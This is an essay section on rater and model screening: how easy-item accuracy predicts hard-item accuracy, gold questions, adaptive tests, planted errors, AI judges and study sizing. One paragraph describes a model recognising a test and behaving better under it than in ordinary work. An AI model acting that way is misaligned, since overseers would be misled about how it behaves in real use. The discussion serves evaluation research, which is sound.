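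Even among related models, the better one overall may not be better on the hardest items. In Park and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters got 61.7% of all the questions right with extended reasoning, and a similar model with 8 billion got 52.2%. But on the 23 questions that at least 93% of examinees missed, the larger model solved six and the smaller one solved nine. Both models solved four of these questions, so the smaller model alone solved five and the larger alone solved two. Equally good models would show a split at least this uneven about 45% of the time by chance, so the result doesn't prove a reversal, but it is a reason to test the hardest items separately.

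### How people extend trust from one answer to another

People who use models often make this inference informally. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) collected 18,972 examples. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed AI model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate.

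People didn't change their minds on most random pairs of questions, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where a change seemed likely. They then trained a small language model to predict these changes. It predicted a change 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. In one example, a right answer to a basic question about color barely changed people's expectations about a difficult chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them.

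This is sensible if the Rasch model holds. Finn gets an easy item of difficulty −2 right 98% of the time and Dan 88% of the time, so a correct answer multiplies the odds that it came from Finn by only 1.1, while a wrong answer multiplies the odds that it came from Dan by 6.6. But if strong models also fail on items that people find easy, as Zhou and colleagues found, a wrong answer to such an item is much weaker evidence against a model.

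People can also trust a model too much. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic and a more capable one that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. A user who gives the second model equal numbers of all three kinds of problem will get wrong answers to a third of them, while a user who gives the first model only arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

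The researchers tested whether this happens with real models by comparing eight models' answers with people's predicted expectations. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 matched those expectations best, scoring 0.569. When users needed to be 99% sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 came last at 0.379, behind Alpaca, a much weaker model, at 0.392.

The second result is only weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the model on the questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that people expected GPT-4 to get roughly 62% of those questions right, and Alpaca about 61%, which is a small difference for a sample of only 500 pairs of questions. The result better supports the conclusion that people's expectations were a poor guide to both models' mistakes.

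### More questions, but the same bias

Models can answer thousands of questions without getting tired, so the low reliability that weakens short tests for people is much less of a problem for models. Finn beats Eva on 20 easy questions only about half the time, but with 1,000 such questions, a model with Finn's ability would almost always beat a model with Eva's.

A developer can also deploy an exact copy of the model that took the test, as long as the settings are the same. In Park and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.1 got 8.8% of the questions right with reasoning turned off and 93.2% with it set to high, so a score from one setting is a poor guide to accuracy in the other.

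More questions don't remove bias, though. Kearns describes contamination, in which a model has seen test questions during training and can repeat the answers from memory. If a model can solve 90% of easy questions and has memorized the answers to half the test, it will score about 95%. A test with ten thousand questions would measure that 95% precisely, but the model would still get only 90% of new easy questions right.

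One check for memorization is to use questions written after the model's training data ends. Park and colleagues tested GPT-5, whose data ended around September 2024, on the November 2024 exam. Accuracy didn't drop on this later exam, which is evidence against simple memorization. But the set has only about 28 questions per year. If the model was right about 90% of the time, the standard error for one year would be nearly six percentage points, so the check could miss a modest effect. Another check is to reword questions or change the names and numbers in them. Kearns cites several studies in which such changes greatly affected models' scores, even though they shouldn't matter.

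A model may also recognize a test and behave differently during it. Crowd workers sometimes recognize gold questions too, but a model's developer may have trained it on many tasks that resemble tests, which gives it more chances to learn to tell tests from ordinary work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* requires that test results stay reliable in use, and a model's results fail that requirement if it tries harder or follows rules more closely when it recognizes a test. Questions that look like ordinary work would help, as would checks on samples of the work itself, but adding more questions or harder ones will not fix the problem.

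### AI models as judges

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of human raters to grade answers or choose between them. These judges need screening too, and how hard an item is to judge depends on what information they get with it. Park and colleagues gave GPT-5 the correct answer to each exam question and asked only whether another model's final answer matched it, for example whether 0.5 is the same as ½. This made even the hardest exam question easy to judge. A judge that does well with the answer key may do much worse without it.

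Suppose a judge model has no answer key, so it solves each question itself and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. It can solve 20% of the hard questions, and half the answers it judges are right, whether or not it can solve the question. If it never makes the same mistake as the model it is judging, it will reject every wrong answer and accept 20% of the right ones, for an accuracy of 60%. But if it reaches the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where the other model is wrong, its accuracy drops to 30%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

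A judge can therefore grade some questions it can't answer, but its accuracy depends on whether its mistakes resemble those of the model it is judging. This could also reverse a ranking of judges. A judge that solves 15% of the hard questions and repeats 10% of the other model's mistakes would be right 52.5% of the time, although it solves fewer of them than the first judge. Some judges can do better by finding a faulty step without solving the whole problem, as Sun and colleagues' evaluator did.

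*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) breaks down AI graders' accuracy on students' science answers by five levels of difficulty. Harder answers tended to be less similar in meaning to the reference answer and to show more signs of contradicting it. This suggests that a grader tested mainly on answers close to the reference may struggle with a correct but unusual one. However, the difficulty levels come from an item response model, so some decline in accuracy from easy to hard is built in. We would need each grader's accuracy at each level to see whether the best graders on easy answers are also the best on hard ones.

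People may not be able to tell which items will be hard for an AI judge. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) reports that human and AI judges can agree about the quality of summaries but differ over which ones are hard to rate. Features of the summaries and their sources partly predicted which summaries were easy for people but hard for AI judges, so a developer could have people rate those.

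Consistency is no substitute for accuracy here either. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) explains that reliability statistics calculated without correct answers describe the set of items, not the judge's accuracy. Clustered errors can even raise these statistics. For example, a judge that always prefers longer answers could look very reliable.

### Which checks carry over to models?

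The basic statistics of screening apply to models as well as people. One example is range restriction, which lowers a correlation when the scores in a group are less spread out. It matters here because a company usually chooses among a few of the strongest models, not all the models on a leaderboard. The average correlation between benchmarks in Zhu's data was 0.79, but by Thorndike's formula it would be about 0.39 in a group with a third of the spread in scores. A benchmark that accurately ranks models released over several years may therefore rank this month's top five poorly.

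Models, like people, can also be tested on hard items with known answers, and the testing is easier with models. A developer can give the same model thousands of easy and hard items, with familiar and unfamiliar content, and see where accuracy falls. The items need to be new to the model, and the developer should sort them by how often similar models fail on them rather than by how hard they look to people.

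Qualifications are weaker evidence about a model than about a person. A medical degree is evidence that a person has years of training and can do many simpler things that no exam covered. A model that passes a medical exam has shown only that it can answer questions like those on the exam, so the developer still needs to test simpler skills separately, even if the model scores well on hard items.

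Of the checks used to screen people, agreement transfers least well to models. It can identify good human raters when most of them are right and their errors are fairly independent. Copies of one model share their training, so they may all make the same mistake, and different models' errors may overlap too. In *Human-Level Accuracy, Non-Human Strategies*, two models both missed an average of 41% of the items that at least one of them missed. The corresponding figure for models and people was 26%. If that pattern holds for other tasks, a person's agreement with a model is better evidence that an answer is right than agreement from a second, equally accurate model.

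## How can a screening test be made to predict accuracy on hard items?

A screening test gives better evidence of accuracy on hard items if it includes some. Most requesters avoid hard gold questions because the answers are expensive to establish, but they can obtain such questions in several ways, which differ in cost and in how hard the questions can be.

### Gold questions near the raters' limit

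The simplest change is to replace the easiest gold questions with ones that competent raters sometimes miss. A requester can try candidate questions on a pilot group and drop those that nearly everyone gets right. Specialists then have to check the questions that most people missed, because most people would also miss an easy question if its answer key were wrong.

*How Many Workers to Ask?* proposes a cheaper way to get gold questions. The requester uses a small initial set to find reliable workers, then uses their answers to set the key for new questions. But because the paper treats the most common answer as correct, this method can't produce a gold question that most workers get wrong.

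Gold questions should also resemble the work. Liu and colleagues tested this with 90 people on Prolific who compared chatbot replies. Some gold questions were real comparisons with clear answers, and others told people which reply to select. The researchers compared people who got all the gold questions right with people who missed at least one. The two groups' accuracy on the other comparisons differed more when the gold questions were real comparisons. Liu and colleagues also recommend that gold questions follow the same distribution as the rest of the work. If the work includes hard comparisons, that recommendation conflicts with their method of choosing the most certain pairs as gold questions.

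Recent projects differ in how closely their screening tests match the work. In *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), raters judged videos that explain research papers. For each paper, they first had to answer seven of ten questions correctly about the background knowledge it requires. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-speaking AI models, describes a separate exam for each subject area, with a passing score of 0.7 for agreement with the reference answers. The expert raters in *MENLO* (2025) judged AI-written text in 47 languages, but their practice tests used English examples, with 80% needed to pass. Passing shows that they understood the criteria, but doesn't show whether they could notice unnatural wording in another language.

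A test can match the content of the work and still be too easy to exclude anyone. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) required people who labeled comments about an uprising in Bangladesh to reach an agreement score of 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All 14 passed, with scores from 0.66 to 0.81, so rejecting low scorers can't have improved these labels, although preparing for the test may have.

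### Adaptive tests

Weiss (2011) explains in *Better Data From Better Measurements Using Computerized Adaptive Testing* that a test made of questions of average difficulty measures people near the average precisely and people far from it much less precisely. An adaptive test avoids this by choosing each question based on the person's answers so far.

The designer first gives all the questions to a large group to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. A new rater starts with a question of average difficulty. After each answer, the computer re-estimates the rater's ability and picks the unused question that is most informative at that level. The next question is usually harder after a correct answer and easier after a wrong one. The test ends after a fixed number of questions or when the standard error is small enough. *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023)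 chose a fixed length by simulating tests of various lengths and comparing their standard errors with those of the original tests.

*Improving measurement quality and efficiency with adaptive theory* (Weiss, 1982) reports that adaptive tests needed half as many questions as conventional tests for the same reliability, and almost one-third as many for the same validity. *Dynamic Question Ordering in Online Surveys* (2016) cites a test of political knowledge that became more accurate with 40% fewer questions when it was made adaptive.

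The closest evidence to rater screening comes from forecasting. Merkle and colleagues used results from 146 people who had completed a set of cognitive tests to simulate a procedure that adapted the order of the tests to each person. Scores correlated with forecasting accuracy at more than 0.5 after the first test, and the correlation leveled off after about an hour of testing. But the procedure gave most people the tests in much the same order, so a fixed order that began with the most informative tests would have worked nearly as well.

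An adaptive test also can't include a question harder than the hardest gold question available. *CAT with a Limited Item Bank* describes a simulation with a pool of 101 questions, in which 36 questions chosen adaptively measured ability more precisely than 36 chosen at random, but the pool was too small to measure people equally well at every level of ability. Finn, whose ability was 2 on the Rasch scale, would also be measured less precisely if the pool lacked hard questions. If the hardest gold questions had a difficulty of 0, 20 of them would estimate Finn's ability with a standard error of 0.69, compared with 0.45 for 20 questions of difficulty 2.

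Practical constraints reduce the savings further. In *Chained computerized adaptive testing for the Force Concept Inventory*, Yasuda (2024) simulated giving students a five-question physics test nine times in a semester. This was about as efficient as giving a full test at the start and end of the course, but became less efficient once the simulation balanced the topics and limited how often each question appeared. A labeling platform would need both constraints, since workers share gold questions.

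### Answers that are expensive or arrive late

Some items are hard only because raters have little time or few tools, and a screening test can use these items if someone with more time or better tools works out the answers first. For example, a rater with ten minutes may be unable to tell whether a summary of 1,000 pages omits something important, but someone who spends a week reading the pages can. The requester pays for that week once and can reuse the question until its answer leaks. This method works for any item that can be settled with enough time, money or equipment, but every new subject needs its own investigation.

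Later events reveal the answers to other items, so a requester can store raters' judgments and score them when a program fails or a forecast event happens. This costs little, but the wait can be very long. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. Only 38 of the questions had known answers when the institute first assessed the results, and the next group will have answers in 2030.

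A screening test can use old cases, whose outcomes are already known, so that nobody has to wait to score it. Test sets for radiologists, for example, use scans from patients whose diagnoses doctors later confirmed. If the cases are public events, though, raters may remember the outcome or look it up.

### Planted errors

A requester can also insert a mistake into work that specialists have verified, such as a proof or a program. The requester then knows what the rater should find. The test should also include untouched copies, so that a rater who reports errors everywhere doesn't get a high score.

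A screening test should require raters to say where the error is. Suppose a rater can find the mistake in a 20-line proof half the time and otherwise guesses. Asking for the faulty line then gives about 2.7 times as much information about the rater's ability as asking whether the proof is sound, because a guess is much less likely to be right.

*SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, used roughly this kind of test, although the flaws may not have been planted. Undergraduates who were going to check mathematics and science questions saw five sound questions and five with factual errors, ambiguous wording or unrealistic difficulty. The pass mark was eight correct classifications, and six of the seven undergraduates passed. A ten-question test is coarse, because someone who classifies 70% of such questions correctly would pass 38% of the time, and someone with 80% accuracy would pass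 68% of the time.

The main objection to planted errors is that they may not resemble natural ones. A changed sign in a proof contradicts the lines around it, whereas a natural mistake may be a false assumption that the whole argument consistently follows. People also tend to plant the kinds of errors they know about, while a model trained on human feedback may mostly make kinds that people overlook. The requester can test for this by including some natural errors that specialists found in real work. If raters who find more planted errors don't also find more natural ones, the planted errors are measuring the wrong skill. This check can't cover natural errors that the specialists missed.

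### Items that specialists can settle

An item that is hard for most raters can be fairly easy for a specialist. According to MIT News, Erik Duhaime, a founder of the medical labeling company Centaur Labs, found that medical students as a group could classify skin lesions more accurately than professional dermatologists. This required continually testing the students on cases with known answers and discarding the opinions of those who did badly.

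Instead of writing gold questions in advance, specialists can check selected answers after raters have done the work, as *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* notes. Many projects already do something similar. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, two people labeled each comment, a senior validator decided when they disagreed, and a small panel handled the most difficult cases. The project kept the original labels alongside the final decision, so each of these comments could become a hard gold question with almost no extra work. But a comment that both people mislabeled in the same way would never reach the validator, so specialists would have to check a random sample of agreed labels to find these.

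Specialists also disagree. The five dentists whose X-ray judgments Han and colleagues analyzed showed surprisingly little agreement, especially when at least one of them saw decay. Specialists' mistakes shrink the measured gaps between raters, but combining several specialists' answers reduces the problem. On questions with two options, if all errors are independent, a ten-point gap between two raters appears as six points when the answer key comes from one specialist who is right 80% of the time, and as about eight points when it is the majority answer of three such specialists. The requester could drop every item on which the specialists disagree, but this would remove many of the hardest ones.

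### Predicting the next level of difficulty

None of these methods provides gold questions for the hardest items. A requester can still measure how raters' accuracy changes as items get harder and use the trend to predict their accuracy on the hardest ones.

The first step is to sort items into bands of difficulty. *PhyGround* (2026) sorted AI-generated videos into four bands by how much raters' scores differed. About 30% of the videos fell into the hardest band, and raters spent the most time on those. Sorting by disagreement doesn't require an answer key, but it classes items that mislead nearly everyone as easy. When there is a key, it is better to sort by how often a separate group of raters gets each item right.

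The requester then scores each rater in the easier bands, fits a trend, and writes down a prediction for the next band before testing it. A straight line fits best when scores are converted to log-odds (the logarithm of the share right divided by the share wrong), because percentages flatten out near 0% and 100%. If raters can guess, the requester should first adjust the scores for guessing.

Suppose Ines and Jon each answer 200 questions in each of four equally spaced difficulty bands, and nobody can guess the answers. A straight line through each rater's results in the first three bands gives the predicted result for the fourth.

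| Rater | Band 1 (easiest) | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4, predicted | Band 4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 98% | 94% | 84% | 63% | 24% |
| Jon | 98% | 88% | 60% | 20% | 22% |

A test made only of band 1 items would not distinguish Ines from Jon, but by band 3 Ines is far more accurate. Either luck hid a difference between them in band 1, or the harder bands require an ability that band 1 doesn't measure.

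The prediction for Jon is nearly right, but the one for Ines is 39 points too high. This could happen if band 4 requires specialist knowledge that neither of them has. Chance is unlikely to explain the error, since the 95% confidence interval for Ines's prediction runs from 42% to 80%. With 50 questions per band, the interval would run from 24% to 90%, and the requester could hardly tell a good prediction from a bad one.

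A correct prediction for band 4 would have been some reason to trust the trend in a fifth band, but not proof, because Ines's trend also looked regular until it failed.

### A study that would answer the main question

In a direct study, researchers would admit raters regardless of their screening scores, so that selection doesn't narrow the range of scores. Every rater would answer the same easy and hard items, and specialists would establish the answers to the hard items without seeing the raters' judgments. The researchers would then report the correlation between accuracy on easy and hard items, as observed and corrected for unreliability. They would also report accuracy on the hard items at each level of screening score, since a correlation doesn't show this.

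About 85 raters give an 80% chance of detecting an observed correlation of 0.3. But measurement noise can make the observed correlation much lower than the true one. If a rater gets 60% of hard items right, an estimate of that accuracy from 30 items has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, which is probably larger than the differences between most raters.

The next table shows how the number of hard items affects the number of raters needed. It assumes a true correlation of 0.5, an easy test with a reliability of 0.66, and a mean accuracy of 60% on hard items, with a standard deviation of 6 points.

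| Hard items per rater | Standard error for one rater | Reliability of the hard score | Expected correlation | Raters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.9 points | 0.31 | 0.23 | 150 |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 0.60 | 0.32 | 77 |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 0.75 | 0.35 | 61 |

A study with 77 raters and 100 hard items could detect a relationship but not measure it well, because a corrected correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.16 to 0.80. With 320 raters, the interval would run from 0.34 to 0.65. If each hard item took ten minutes, the larger study would need about 5,300 hours of work on the hard items alone. This is expensive, but a company that buys labels on a large scale could afford it.

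The study should include hard items of several kinds, such as planted errors, natural errors and questions that only specialists can answer, because one overall correlation could hide a strong relationship for one kind and none for another.

### Items whose answers stay unknown

Even this study would cover only items whose answers someone can obtain. Specialists can settle a question when their field has a good method for it, and that method may also help raters do better on the question. If the correlation were similar whether the answers came from specialists, long investigations or later events, we would have more reason to expect it to hold for items whose answers no one can obtain. If it varied widely, we would have little basis for choosing any one figure for those items.

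In the forecasting tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Relying on the most accurate short-term forecasters would therefore have made little difference to the estimates. Nobody knows yet which long-term estimates are right, so the correlations don't show whether short-term accuracy predicts long-term accuracy. When the 2030 questions resolve, researchers can first check whether the forecasters who did best over the first few years also did best over eight.
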